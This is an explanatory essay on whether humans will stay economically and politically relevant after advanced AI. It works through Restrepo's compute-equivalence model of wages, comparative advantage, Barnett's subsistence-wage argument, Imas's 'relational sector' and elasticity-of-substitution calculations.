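# Will humans still matter fifty years after advanced AI? The arguments and the difficulty of forecasting

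## What does it mean to say that humans will remain relevant?

Asking whether humans will remain relevant means asking what place they will have once artificial intelligence (AI) can do nearly everything people do. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree. Some hold that people will always find a role, while others hold that AI will replace them as engines replaced working horses.

Some people on both sides of the debate assume that machines will become very capable. The IC2 Institute's *Will AI Really Replace Our Jobs?* quotes the economist Noah Smith, who accepts that AI may become better than people at every conceivable task but still thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the vast majority of people will have well-paid jobs. The computer scientist David Duvenaud (2025), in *Will AI make us obsolete?*, expects AI developers to build better replacements for people in almost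 every role, including artist and friend. He thinks this will happen by default if AI and robotics keep improving, even without a plot by rogue machines.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "relevant". In an undated survey, the research firm Emerj asked AI researchers whether humans would matter once machines far exceeded them. Only one respondent was sure that humans would become irrelevant, and a third of respondents thought it could go either way. Most expected people to have some role, and some expected people to stay in control of the machines. These predictions differ because people could have a role without being in control, as pets do in a household.

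### Five senses of relevance

Relevance has at least five senses, and a prediction can be right for one and wrong for another.

- Needed for production: the economy would suffer badly if people stopped working. The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, offers a simple test. If half of all people stopped working today, the economy would collapse. Once machines can do all the work, he argues, nobody would miss them.
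- Paid: someone gives people money for their work. A wage can exist and still be too low to live on, so a claim that people will have paid work says little until it comes with an amount.
- Wanted as a human: buyers, patients or citizens prefer a person even where a machine could do the same job. Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of AI at Google DeepMind, described this to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Imas uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services whose value depends partly on a human having taken part. Ballet is the obvious case, and some people feel the same about the person who makes their coffee.
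- Holding power: people decide how firms, governments and culture develop, or can at least block what they object to. An interview with Duvenaud by the careers charity 80,000 Hours treats the economic, cultural and political loss of power as separate matters. Duvenaud adds that people's control over their own states is already weak in many ways, most plainly in a country like North Korea.
- Mattering morally: what happens to people counts for its own sake, whether or not they are useful to anyone. A newborn baby matters in this sense and produces nothing.

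Moral importance differs from the other kinds of relevance because no employment figure or election result could show that people had lost it. But whether those in power act as though people matter can change.

A person can be relevant in one sense but not in another. No employer needs a wealthy retiree's work, and the retiree earns no wage. But they live comfortably on dividends and a pension, vote in elections, and may vote their shares at a company's annual meeting. Someone who looks after a parent with dementia is in nearly the opposite position. The parent needs the work and probably wants this particular person to do it, but the carer earns nothing, and the national accounts exclude the work.

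Retirement is also a large-scale example of life without paid work. The economist Tyler Cowen (2026), in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, points out that people now live longer, stay healthier and stop working earlier. He expects AI to extend this pattern, with years of intense work followed by a long period of leisure. But today's retirees live in an economy that still needs younger workers, and nobody has yet seen a society in which almost everyone lives without paid work.

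People can also have income without power. Imas told Patel that he worries about universal basic income, a regular state payment to everybody, for this reason. At present people own their labour and can turn it into income. If they lived on a government cheque instead, they would depend on whoever held office. Imas sees less of this danger in giving everyone a share of capital, because the recipients would have property rights in it. People might be equally well off under either arrangement at first, but their income could be much easier to take away under universal basic income.

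### AGI, compute and labour share

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do all economically useful work that people do. "Advanced AI" means AI at or beyond that level. Compute is the computing capacity available to run AI systems. Restrepo connects the two in a short equation for the amount of any kind of work that gets done:

X = L + Q/α

Here L is the human labour used in the work, Q is the compute used, and α is the amount of compute needed to replace one unit of human labour. If α is 20, then 100 units of compute can replace five units of human labour. If α is infinite, no machine can do the work. On this definition, AGI has arrived when α is finite for every kind of work in the economy.

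The definition is demanding because it covers physical work as well as desk work. In another respect it is quite weak, because a finite α may still be enormous, in which case a machine could do the job but would cost far more than a person. AGI in this sense makes it feasible to automate everything, but it may still be sensible to leave many tasks to people.

Restrepo's treatment of therapy and medicine is more open to dispute. He assumes that enough compute can make up for a missing "human touch", and asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a superhuman medical system because it lacked that touch. His argument is persuasive where people mainly care about the result, but much less so for a ballet, where the audience comes to see people dance. Someone who thinks that no amount of compute could replace the dancers has already rejected part of the definition, and should say so before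 arguing about its implications.

Compute deserves a term of its own because knowing how to automate all work is different from having enough machines to do it. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations per second. Using an estimate from early 2023, he puts the peak capacity of all the world's computers at about 10^21, which is the raw processing power of between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains. The comparison is rough, because capacity has grown since then and operations per second are a crude measure of what a brain does.

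The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to people for their work. The rest goes to the owners of capital, such as buildings, machines, land and shares in companies. Patel puts the labour share at roughly 60% and says it has stayed near that level for a very long time. Imas says it is uncertain whether the share has fallen in recent decades, partly because accounting methods have changed.

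Wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income and workers receive 60. Later it produces 1,000 units and workers receive 70. The labour share has dropped from 60% to 7%, but the workers are better off. Restrepo reaches a more extreme result, in which people are paid even though the economy doesn't need them. The labour share falls towards zero, but wages stay above zero and, under his assumptions, average wages end up higher than they were before AGI.

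### What AI can do in late 2026

In late 2026, the best AI models work at an expert level on many computer tasks, but they do not yet do a whole job as well as a good employee. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, solved two open problems in theoretical physics. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026) calls the model "almost" AGI, which he defines narrowly as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer. This definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most actual jobs. Even within it, he finds areas where the model falls well behind people. He says these gaps are harder to describe than they used to be because they are no longer just simple errors or invented facts.

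The research group Epoch AI has tried to measure how far AI still is from doing the work of its own office staff. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results as they would a colleague's. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In a smaller attempt the previous February, a senior researcher tried to hand over his own tasks, and AI failed all of them. The two sets of tasks differ, so the improvement is hard to quantify. In November, Hong (2026) tested six models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability. None met Epoch's standard for an employee.

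A model that cannot replace any single employee may still let a smaller team do the same work. Jason Furman, who used to run the White House Council of Economic Advisers, writes in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026) that he believes about ten people with AI could now do most of what its staff of about thirty-five did then. This is an experienced manager's judgement, not the result of a trial, and Furman says that many friends and former colleagues reacted badly to an earlier version of the claim. He considers whether AI *should* replace such people a separate and more important question. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) is more cautious, suggesting that AI is poised to take over many of the tasks within jobs but perhaps not the jobs themselves.

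### Two clocks

"Fifty years from now" means 2076, while "fifty years after AGI" depends on when AGI arrives. It means 2080 if AGI arrives in 2030, and 2100 if it arrives in 2050.

Whether a forecast proves right can depend on whether the fifty years are counted from today or from the arrival of AGI. Suppose someone predicts that most adults will still have jobs in 2076, and they do. If AGI arrived in 2030, the prediction has held through 46 years of AGI, which is a hard test. If AGI arrived in 2070, it has held through only six. If AGI has not arrived at all, the result is no evidence of how people fare alongside machines that can do everything. Counting from AGI avoids this problem but requires agreement on when AGI arrived.

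The fifty years may never have a clear starting point. Cowen accepts that very powerful AI is coming but thinks of it as a continuum, with no particular point at which AGI begins. The starting date also depends on how advanced AI is defined. On Mollick's narrow definition, the fifty years are about to begin and would end close to 2076. On Restrepo's broad definition, they begin only when machines can feasibly do the last kind of human work. A single occupation could then delay the start for decades after machines had become able to do everything else.

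Inventions also take time to come into general use. Cowen says that the United States took forty years to distribute electricity well. He expects strong AI to spread faster, though not within a year or two. If AI did take forty years, a forecast for fifty years after AGI would describe a society with only ten years' experience of the technology in full use.

### Conditional claims and forecasts

Much of the writing on this subject makes conditional claims about whether people will keep a place if machines can do all useful work. A forecast adds that the condition will be met, usually by some date. Smith's claim about jobs and Restrepo's result are both conditional. Restrepo states two premises, that the economy develops AGI and that compute grows without limit, and someone who expects neither can still accept his reasoning from them.

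Imas told Patel that economists have been "famously terrible at forecasting", so he prefers to start from an outcome, such as a labour share of zero, and ask what would have to be true of the economy for it to happen. The answer shows which data are worth collecting. This is a sensible way to use a model, although it doesn't estimate how likely the outcome is.

Others doubt that the condition will be met. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) reprints a series of questions by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who grants that current models have impressive capabilities. Acemoglu thinks of intelligence as general-purpose and well adapted to its surroundings, and suggests that AI companies may be producing "distorted intelligence" instead of superintelligence. If so, plenty of human work may remain because machines cannot do it properly. Smith's view concerns a world where machines can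 do that work, so this outcome would not be evidence for it.

The two kinds of disagreement are easy to confuse once someone gives a single number. Let A stand for AGI arriving by 2050, and N for people no longer being needed for production in 2076. Then

P(N) = P(A) × P(N | A) + P(not A) × P(N | not A)

where P(N | A) is the probability of N if A happens. Imagine one forecaster who gives AGI by 2050 a 50% chance, and thinks that people would then have a 60% chance of no longer being needed. Another is 90% sure of AGI by 2050 but puts the chance of people no longer being needed at only 34% if it comes. Let both allow a 2% chance that people are no longer needed even without AGI by 2050. Both arrive at an overall figure of about 31%. They agree on the forecast and disagree about almost everything behind it, and the same piece of news could move them by very different amounts.

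We therefore need to match each piece of evidence to the right part of the question. The scores from Epoch's office tasks bear on how close AGI is, but are of very little use for predicting what people would do after it arrived. The long record of displaced workers finding other jobs comes entirely from a time when machines could not do everything, so it supports an optimistic view of life after AGI only if the forces that created those jobs would still operate once machines could do the new jobs too.

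## Would people still earn wages if machines could do every job?

This section covers whether people would still matter as earners, including whether they could live on their pay. Economists who expect people to keep paid work alongside superior machines often cite comparative advantage. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less of other things to do it than anyone else would, even if someone else does the task better.

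Take a law office with two workers, Ada and Ben.

| | Contracts per hour | Letters per hour | What one letter costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 6 | 12 | half a contract |
| Ben | 1 | 6 | one-sixth of a contract |

Ada is better than Ben at both typing letters and drafting contracts, but the office gives up more contracts when she types a letter than when he does. Suppose the office needs 24 letters a day and Ada works eight hours. Typing them herself takes two hours and leaves her time to draft 36 contracts. If Ben spends four hours typing them, she can draft 48. His four hours are worth up to 12 contracts to her, or three an hour, while he could draft only one an hour himself. Any wage between one and three contracts an hour leaves both of them better off.

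An hour of Ben's typing saves Ada half an hour, so his hourly wage can't exceed the value of half an hour of her time. Suppose the office can run copies of Ada for $2 an hour. Half an hour of a copy's time costs $1, so nobody will pay Ben more than $1 an hour to type. He still has a comparative advantage in typing, but he can no longer live on the wage it earns him.

### Scarce compute

Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, argues that people would still have work however good AI becomes, because the world has only so much compute at any moment and people need none of it to work. Suppose a unit of compute can produce $1,000 of value as a doctor in an hour's appointment, or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200 in the same hour. Moving the compute from engineering to medicine would lose $1,000 of value, so the patient sees the human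 doctor, even though the AI would produce five times as much value in the appointment.

Many of Smith's readers objected that compute would become too cheap for this to matter. He replied that the argument holds however abundant compute becomes. More AI makes society richer, richer people want more from AI, and so the value of AI's best uses keeps rising. If income per head reached $10 million, he suggests, rich people would happily pay $300 for a haircut.

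This reply is only partly convincing, because the price of compute depends on the least valuable job it is doing, not the most valuable. Suppose compute becomes so plentiful that the best use left for another unit is worth $300. The human doctor does a fifth as much good per hour as the AI, so an hour of her work now saves only $60 of compute. Using the AI in her place still has an opportunity cost, but it is too low to support a doctor's salary. *Why I'm worried about job loss* accepts that people may keep a comparative advantage, but denies that this settles how much they earn, how many jobs there are or who receives the gains.

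When Smith reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* two years later, he stressed that his claim was conditional. He said people could keep good jobs if something limited the amount of AI without also limiting people. His examples were a shortage of compute and restrictions on the energy and land that data centres can use.

### Restrepo's model

Restrepo models how scarce compute would affect wages across a whole economy. He starts from the equation X = L + Q/α, where X is the amount of work done, L is labour, Q is compute, and α is the compute that replaces one unit of labour. Output depends on how much of each kind of work gets done, and doubling every kind of work doubles output (constant returns to scale). He assumes that compute is finite at any date but grows without limit.

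He then divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work must expand, or become ever more valuable, for the economy to keep growing. His examples include producing food and energy, delivering goods, and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay at the same level while the economy grows, without its price rising out of control. He suggests that this includes hospitality, crafts, literature and perhaps the work of academic economists.

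Restrepo's term "bottleneck" is slightly confusing. He uses it only to describe how strongly growth depends on a type of work, and in his model machines can do all of the bottleneck work. The economists Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, discuss how people at the conference where he presented the model took the word to mean a step that AI cannot do, such as supplying a bank account number.

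#### Why machines take over every bottleneck

Suppose people made all the deliveries and machines did everything else. As compute grew, farms and factories would produce more and more goods, but the number of deliveries would stay the same, so the value of an additional delivery would rise without limit. Eventually firms would gain more by using compute for deliveries than for other work, and machines would make deliveries too. The same reasoning applies to every other bottleneck.

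This seems to conflict with comparative advantage, which suggests that people and machines should specialise. But Restrepo points out that David Ricardo, the nineteenth-century economist behind the principle, did not show that both sides must specialise completely. When a very large country trades with a small one, the large country may make both goods and set their relative price. A thousand Adas drafting contracts would need far more letters than Ben could type, so some Adas would have to type as well. Ben could keep his job, but a letter would be worth only what it cost an Ada to type.

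#### Why people and compute add together

Once machines work in every bottleneck, people and compute become interchangeable. If a worker does a job that would otherwise take 20 units of compute, the economy can use those 20 units elsewhere. Having the worker is the same as having 20 more units of compute. In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, total output is

Y = A × (Q + Σ CEU(s) × H(s))

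Y is output, Q is compute, and A is the output from one more unit of compute. H(s) is the number of people with skill s. CEU(s), short for "compute-equivalent units", is the compute needed to replace one of those people in the work they can do that requires the most compute. Σ means the sum over all skills.

Before AGI, people and machines make each other more productive. If output is √(L × Q), with 100 workers (L) and 100 units of compute (Q), raising compute to 400 units doubles both output and the value of an extra worker. In Restrepo's equation, by contrast, an extra worker with a CEU of 20 adds 20 × A however much compute there is, so adding compute makes the economy larger without making the worker more productive.

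#### Why wages have a ceiling

In a competitive market, workers earn what they add to output. The long-run wage for a skill used in automated bottleneck work is therefore A × CEU(s), the price of a unit of compute times the number of units needed to do the same work. A plumber whose work would take 20 units of compute earns the price of 20 units. If the plumber charged more, customers would buy the compute instead.

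In Restrepo's model, people earn less in supplementary work that firms have left to humans. Firms leave that work to people because so many are available to do it that their pay is below the cost of using machines. If pay rose above that cost, firms would use machines for some of the work.

Even in a rich society, the price of a machine's service would limit what people pay a human for the same service. A patient with an income of $10 million could afford a $2,000 appointment with a human provider, but has little reason to pay that much if an equally good machine costs $300. This could change if patients preferred human providers, because the machine's service would then be a different product.

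Smith expects the opportunity cost of AI to rise without limit, whereas the price of compute in Restrepo's basic model settles at a constant, A. Restrepo's extension of the model to scientific research is closer to Smith's view. If compute grows at a rate g, technology grows at g/β and output at g + g/β, where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Better technology makes both compute and people more productive, so in this model production workers' wages also keep rising. They rise more slowly than output because workers do not share in the growth that comes from additional compute.

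All of this depends on compute keeping its value. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) shows that even a fixed stock of compute earns a return only while it limits how much the economy can process. If data centres had plenty of chips but too little electricity, a worker who saved chip time would not be saving anything scarce. Restrepo partly allows for this by letting Q stand for compute and energy together where necessary.

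#### Why labour's share falls while total wages rise

If all skills earn their full compute-equivalent value, labour's share of income is the human part of total resources:

Σ CEU(s) × H(s) / (Q + Σ CEU(s) × H(s))

This formula gives an upper bound, because the share is lower if some people do supplementary work for less. If the population is stable, the numerator stays the same while Q keeps growing, so the share tends to zero.

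To show that wages would nevertheless not fall on average, Restrepo imagines a small group of workers who leave the AGI economy for a "no-AGI zone" to produce things the old way. Because returns to scale are constant, they can reproduce the old economy in miniature and earn the old average wage. The main economy loses what they were adding to its output, which equals their current wage. If the old wage were higher, moving them would increase total output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so the current average wage cannot be lower than the old one.

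The result concerns the sum of all wages, so some people can lose. It also compares the AGI economy with one that has no compute at all. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), responding to Restrepo in *Discussion*, consider the benefit to workers "much less assured". Today's economy has already automated a lot of work, and they think it is unclear whether moving from partial to full automation would help workers. They cite research by David Autor and Thompson that found wages have historically fallen when machines took over workers' most expert tasks.

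Restrepo's own account of the transition includes some sudden losses. If a shortage of compute holds automation back, total wages rise smoothly. If the obstacle is that nobody yet knows how to automate certain tasks, people who can do them may earn a large premium for a time. Once machines can do the last task in a trade, the premium disappears at once and pay falls to the cost of the compute needed to do the work. Smith describes a similar result in a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages partly collapse when machines take over the economy's last task.

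### How soon could labour's share fall to 1%?

Restrepo's figures allow a rough estimate of how much compute it would take to reduce labour's share to 1%, although the calculation is not his. He puts the world's computers at 10^21 operations per second and, when estimating labour's share, uses a range of 10^15 to 10^18 per brain. Eight billion brains would then perform between 8 × 10^24 and 8 × 10^27 operations per second. Compute would have to be 99 times this, or about 8 × 10^26 to 8 × 10^29, which is about 20 to 30 doublings from 10^21.

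Companies have built many more chips since early 2023. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that they had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The total is therefore about 4 × 10^22 operations per second, or forty times Restrepo's figure, which leaves between 14 and 24 doublings.

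The table gives the number of years before compute is large enough to hold labour's share to 1%.

| Compute doubles every | Years from early 2023, starting at 10^21 | Years from the end of 2025, starting at 4 × 10^22 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 15–22 | 11–18 |
| 1 year | 20–30 | 14–24 |
| 2.5 years | 49–74 | 36–61 |

Recent growth has been close to the fastest of these rates. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, or doubled about every nine months. But Epoch AI doubts this can continue without a dramatic change in the economy, because spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output.

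Progress in chips may slow as well. Thompson and colleagues cite figures showing that the performance of ordinary microprocessors improved 52% a year between 1994 and 2003, but only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. Chips designed for AI have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. The slowest case in the table is therefore a serious possibility, and fifty years might not be enough if it happens.

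Errors in the count of chips make little difference to these dates. Most estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span about a factor of two, or one doubling. Counting 16-bit operations instead of 8-bit ones would halve the total, adding one more doubling. Uncertainty about the brain's computing power matters far more, because those estimates span a factor of a thousand, or about ten doublings.

Even a perfect measurement of the brain would not give us α, because a program might need much more or much less compute than a brain to do the same work. If replacing a worker took a thousand times as much compute as the highest brain estimate, the labour share would take another ten doublings to reach 1%. The calculation also leaves out robots, which much physical work would require. The formula applies only after machines can do all bottleneck work, so the dates in the table are not forecasts of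 when AGI will arrive.

If labour's share of income fell from 60% to 1% without any fall in total wages, the economy would have to become at least 60 times larger. Over fifty years, that means growth of about 8.5% a year, an extraordinary rate. If growth is slower, either labour's share will stay above 1% or total wages will fall.

Benzell told Fradkin that labour's share of income had more than a 90% chance of falling very far within a century of AGI, perhaps to between 5% and 20%. But he put the chance of a share below 1% at less than 10%, partly because some payments have to go to a person. In a Jewish ceremony for a firstborn son, for example, the family gives five silver coins to a member of the priestly line. Both thought average real wages would probably be higher a century after AGI. Benzell put the chance at about 70%, and Fradkin at about 80%.

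### What happened to the horses

In the early 1980s, the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to the horses that tractors had driven out of farming. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things but were replaced anyway, which Smith considers the most frightening limitation of his argument. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, he explains that horses took up urban land for their stables and a lot of human time for their care. Feed wasn't the problem, since calories became cheaper, but once motor vehicles arrived, people could use the land and time more profitably.

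A horse's work was still worth something, but less than the resources that kept the horse alive. People would face the same danger if machines competed with them for land and energy. Compute limits only AI, but AI and people both need energy. If turning more energy into compute were easy and profitable, the owners of AI could bid up energy prices until many people could not afford fuel or even food. Smith sees partial precedents in the Colorado River, where farming businesses use most of the water and households sometimes run short, and in India in the late 1800s, where some historians believe export crops worsened a famine.

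He doubts that AI would go so far. Governments would probably intervene before people starved, and chips are hard to make even when energy is plentiful. The cost of a chip factory has doubled roughly every four years, while energy prices have changed little, so the main obstacles appear to be specific to compute. This argument is reasonable for now, but it weakens if AI learns to build chip factories cheaply.

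### How wages could fall below subsistence

Writing for Epoch AI, Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, sets out the pessimistic case using a standard production function:

Y = T × L^a × K^b × W^c, where a + b + c = 1

T is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land or any other essential input that investment cannot increase. Machines that can do every job count as labour. The wage is what one more unit of labour adds to output, so it falls when L grows faster than everything else.

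Suppose, for illustration, that a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1. If AGI multiplies the supply of labour by 1,000 while capital, land and technology stay the same, the wage falls to about 6% of its old level. If capital also grows 1,000 times, the wage falls only to about 50%, and doubling T would restore it. With these numbers, wages collapse suddenly only if labour grows much faster than capital. Barnett thinks this could happen, because the world's compute doubles every few years while doubling the US railway network would be extremely difficult.

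But he also thinks AI might build infrastructure and improve technology fast enough to keep wages rising for many years. His long-run pessimism comes from physical limits to innovation. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Growth must therefore stop at some point, after which more machines would mean lower wages. This is a good argument about the very distant future, but it has little bearing on the next fifty years unless AI brings us close to those limits extremely quickly.

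Land could matter sooner if it is harder to replace than Barnett's equation assumes. In the equation, land receives the same share of income however scarce it becomes. But if food production needs a minimum area and data centres or solar farms compete for the same land, landowners could take a growing share. A worker's wage might then buy more software than before but less food.

The cost of staying alive would no longer limit how far wages can fall. In an economy without AI, if pay falls too low to keep workers alive, the workforce shrinks and pay recovers. Where machines can do all the work, they can replace the missing workers, so pay can fall to whatever it costs to run the machines. Barnett expects this to be less than it costs to keep a person alive, since machines don't get tired and could produce more from the same energy.

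He guesses that human wages have a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100, counting from January 2025 rather than from the arrival of AGI. The odds allow for laws that protect human workers and for customers who prefer people. They are his judgement, not an output of the production function, which could give almost any date depending on the numbers put into it.

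### Restrepo's reply

Restrepo acknowledges that his result on wages assumes compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If production also needs land, people in the no-AGI zone must compete for it with the AGI economy. They may be able to farm and build as before but unable to afford the land. Benzell has the same concern about the wood in a forest, which AI might use up before anyone could go back to living from it.

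Restrepo replies that AGI would help increase the supply of energy and usable land, which would limit the damage. He adds that people own land as well as their labour. Even if land became scarce, he argues, the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, so people as a whole would be no poorer, even without counting any income from compute.

The second reply is about people's total income, not each person's. Suppose wages bring in 60 units of income and land brings in 10. After AGI, wages bring in 20 and land brings in 80. The total rises from 70 to 100, as Restrepo's argument requires. But a tenant who lives on wages has lost two-thirds of their income and probably faces a higher rent, while a landowner has become rich. In the no-AGI zone, people who owned enough land could still live as before, but everyone else would have to outbid whoever wanted land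 for machines.

Thompson and colleagues object that land and energy may limit growth as well as wages. Restrepo assumes constant returns from labour and compute alone, but shortages of materials such as rare earth minerals could hold back the economy however much compute there was. For his results to hold, they argue, AI would have to replace materials, space and energy as well as human work. Otherwise, output would grow more slowly than compute, and the price of the scarce inputs would help determine the value of a worker's time.

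They also doubt that people's wants grow in proportion to output. As people get richer, they spend a larger share of their income on things like health care, entertainment and education. They may have enough of some goods, but not everyone can have others, such as the best house on a street. Such scarce goods could take up much of people's income even when machines have made most products very cheap.

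But cheap AI would not necessarily make land more expensive for households. According to *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, the price of a fixed good rises only if automation reduces total spending on the automated good, leaving people with more money to bid for the fixed one. If the price of AI services halves and people buy three times as much, their spending on AI rises by half and they have less to spend on land. This result concerns competition between buyers, so it does not remove Barnett's worry that the land might be wanted for data centres.

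Wages could also fall if investors stopped providing equipment and workplaces for people because robots offered a higher return. A surveyor without instruments or an office gets much less done. Benzell notes that Restrepo's model doesn't allow for this effect. Benzell and Fradkin discuss the possibility that firms are already investing less in training some young workers for a similar reason.

On the other hand, people could keep many jobs for a long time because machines cost too much. Thompson and colleagues cite a study led by Maja Svanberg of tasks that computer vision can already do. It estimated that employing people would still make economic sense for decades, even if the cost of automation fell by half every year. Thompson and colleagues suggest that expensive computing could keep an economy from ever accumulating the abundant compute that Restrepo's end state requires. People would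 then keep their wages, even though machines could in principle do the work.

Low wages need not mean poverty if people have other income. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much better off even as wages collapse, because they would have income from investments and other sources. Their company, Mechanize, is trying to automate work, so they have a stake in the question. Their conclusion is consistent with Restrepo's equations, in which nearly all income goes to the owners of compute, because the equations do not determine who those owners are. Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating compute as a public resource and sharing out its returns, much as a government might with land or oil.

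## Would buyers and citizens still want a human?

A cheap machine limits what people can charge for the same service. But some customers may still prefer a human, so humans could stay relevant even if no employer needs their skills.

The economist Daniel Susskind describes three limits on how much work machines would take over, even if they were more productive than people at every economically useful task.

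- General equilibrium limits come from comparative advantage, which could leave people with some work, though perhaps for very little pay.
- Preference limits come from customers who like a person to do the work.
- Moral limits come from the belief that a human ought to do it, whatever customers would prefer.

Chess is a good example of a preference limit. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, he wondered whether people would still play chess. Programs now beat every human player, yet by 2022 the game was more popular than at any time since 1972. Spectators enjoy seeing what a human mind can do. Other customers want empathy. A dying patient, for example, may want company from someone who can also feel fear, even if a machine can recognise that the patient is afraid.

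Susskind warns against confusing the way people do a job with what customers want from it. Taxpayers used to sit down with an accountant, but most just wanted a completed tax return, and many now use software. Patients may come to care only about getting the right diagnosis, though perhaps they will still want a human doctor to tell them they have cancer.

### Imas's relational sector

Imas argued in *What will be scarce?* (April 2026) that customers' preference for dealing with a person could support a substantial part of the economy. AI makes standardised goods cheap, which leaves people with more money. As they get richer, they spend a growing share of their money in the relational sector, where a service is worth more because a human provides it, and that spending pays for human jobs.

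Imas told Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason*, that artists and performers are "red herrings". He is thinking mainly of nurses, teachers, therapists, childcare workers and hospitality staff. He accepts that labour's share of income may fall, but expects it to stay well above zero. He also limits the argument to rich countries, because many poorer ones depend on producing commodities that AI would make cheap.

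He uses farming as his historical model. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do now. Food became so cheap that households had money left for other things, and workers moved into factories and later into services. Part of this shift was a price effect, in which spending changes because some goods become cheaper than others. The rest was an income effect, in which richer people want different things. Economists measure the income effect with income elasticity. If income rises by 10% and spending on restaurant meals rises by 15%, restaurant meals have an income elasticity of 1.5 and take up a growing share of the budget.

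*Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2020) estimated both effects from household data for the United States and India and from the postwar records of 39 countries. Imas cites its finding that income effects explain more than 75% of the movement between sectors. This is strong evidence that richer people buy more services, but much weaker evidence that they want humans to provide them. Banks and schools employed people throughout this period because no machine could do the work, so customers could not choose one.

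Imas also compares American households in a single year, 2022, when the richest fifth spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth. The gap was wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. But a restaurant bill also pays for food, rent and equipment, and some parents pay school fees for the qualification more than for the teacher's company.

His most vivid example is the coffee chain Starbucks, which automated more of its work and cut staff, then decided that this had been a mistake. It began hiring more baristas per shop, and its chief executive, Brian Niccol, credited handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats with persuading customers to stay. The company changed all these things together, so it is hard to tell how much the baristas mattered. Customers were also comparing the baristas with today's coffee machines, not with a charming robot that made the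 drink for a tenth of the price. Starbucks told Lichtenberg that it will expand its use of AI wherever this helps staff and customers.

Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch* argues more broadly that people still do many jobs that machines could have taken over long ago. Some probably survive because customers prefer a person. Others may survive because the machine costs more or does the job worse, and those could disappear as machines improve.

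### How the human share could rise or fall

Automated goods would become much cheaper than human services, so a lot depends on how readily buyers switch. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If a good's relative price rises by 1%, buyers cut their purchases of it by about σ% relative to the alternative. When σ is constant, the human share of spending is

S = h × r^(1−σ) / (h × r^(1−σ) + 1 − h)

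Here h is the initial share, and r is the factor by which the price of human-provided goods has risen relative to that of automated ones.

Suppose human-provided goods start at 20% of spending and automated goods become 100 times cheaper relative to them. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5, the human-provided share of spending rises to (0.2 × 100^0.5) / (0.2 × 100^0.5 + 0.8), or about 71%. If σ is 2, it falls to (0.2 × 100^(−1)) / (0.2 × 100^(−1) + 0.8), or about 0.25%.

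The table also shows how many human hours customers would buy. It assumes that total income, measured in automated goods, rises a hundredfold too, and that the worker receives the full price of a human service.

| σ | Human share of spending | Human hours bought, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% | 3.6 times as many |
| 1 | 20% | the same |
| 2 | 0.25% | one-eightieth |

In the bottom row, a few people would earn enough to buy a hundred times as many automated goods as before, and almost everyone else in the sector would have no customers. Displaced workers would compete for the few remaining jobs, so pay would probably not stay so high.

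The formula leaves out the income effect that Imas relies on. When σ is 2, higher prices cut the ratio of spending on human-provided goods to spending on automated ones by a factor of 100, so the income effect would have to raise it by the same factor to keep the share at 20%.

Nobody knows the right value of σ. Imas told Patel that economists have no data on how much more customers would pay to keep a person in each service. He would like to offer people versions of the same service with different tasks automated and see what they choose.

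### Trammell's doubts

Philip Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, accepts that even a mild liking for human services could come to dominate spending. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he illustrates this with a formula for a consumer's satisfaction:

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

In one model, machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human services only one, but each additional machine-made good adds less than the last. If the quantity of human services stays at 1 while the quantity of machine-made goods rises from 1 to 10, the human share of spending rises from 9% to 99%, because another machine-made good is then worth almost nothing.

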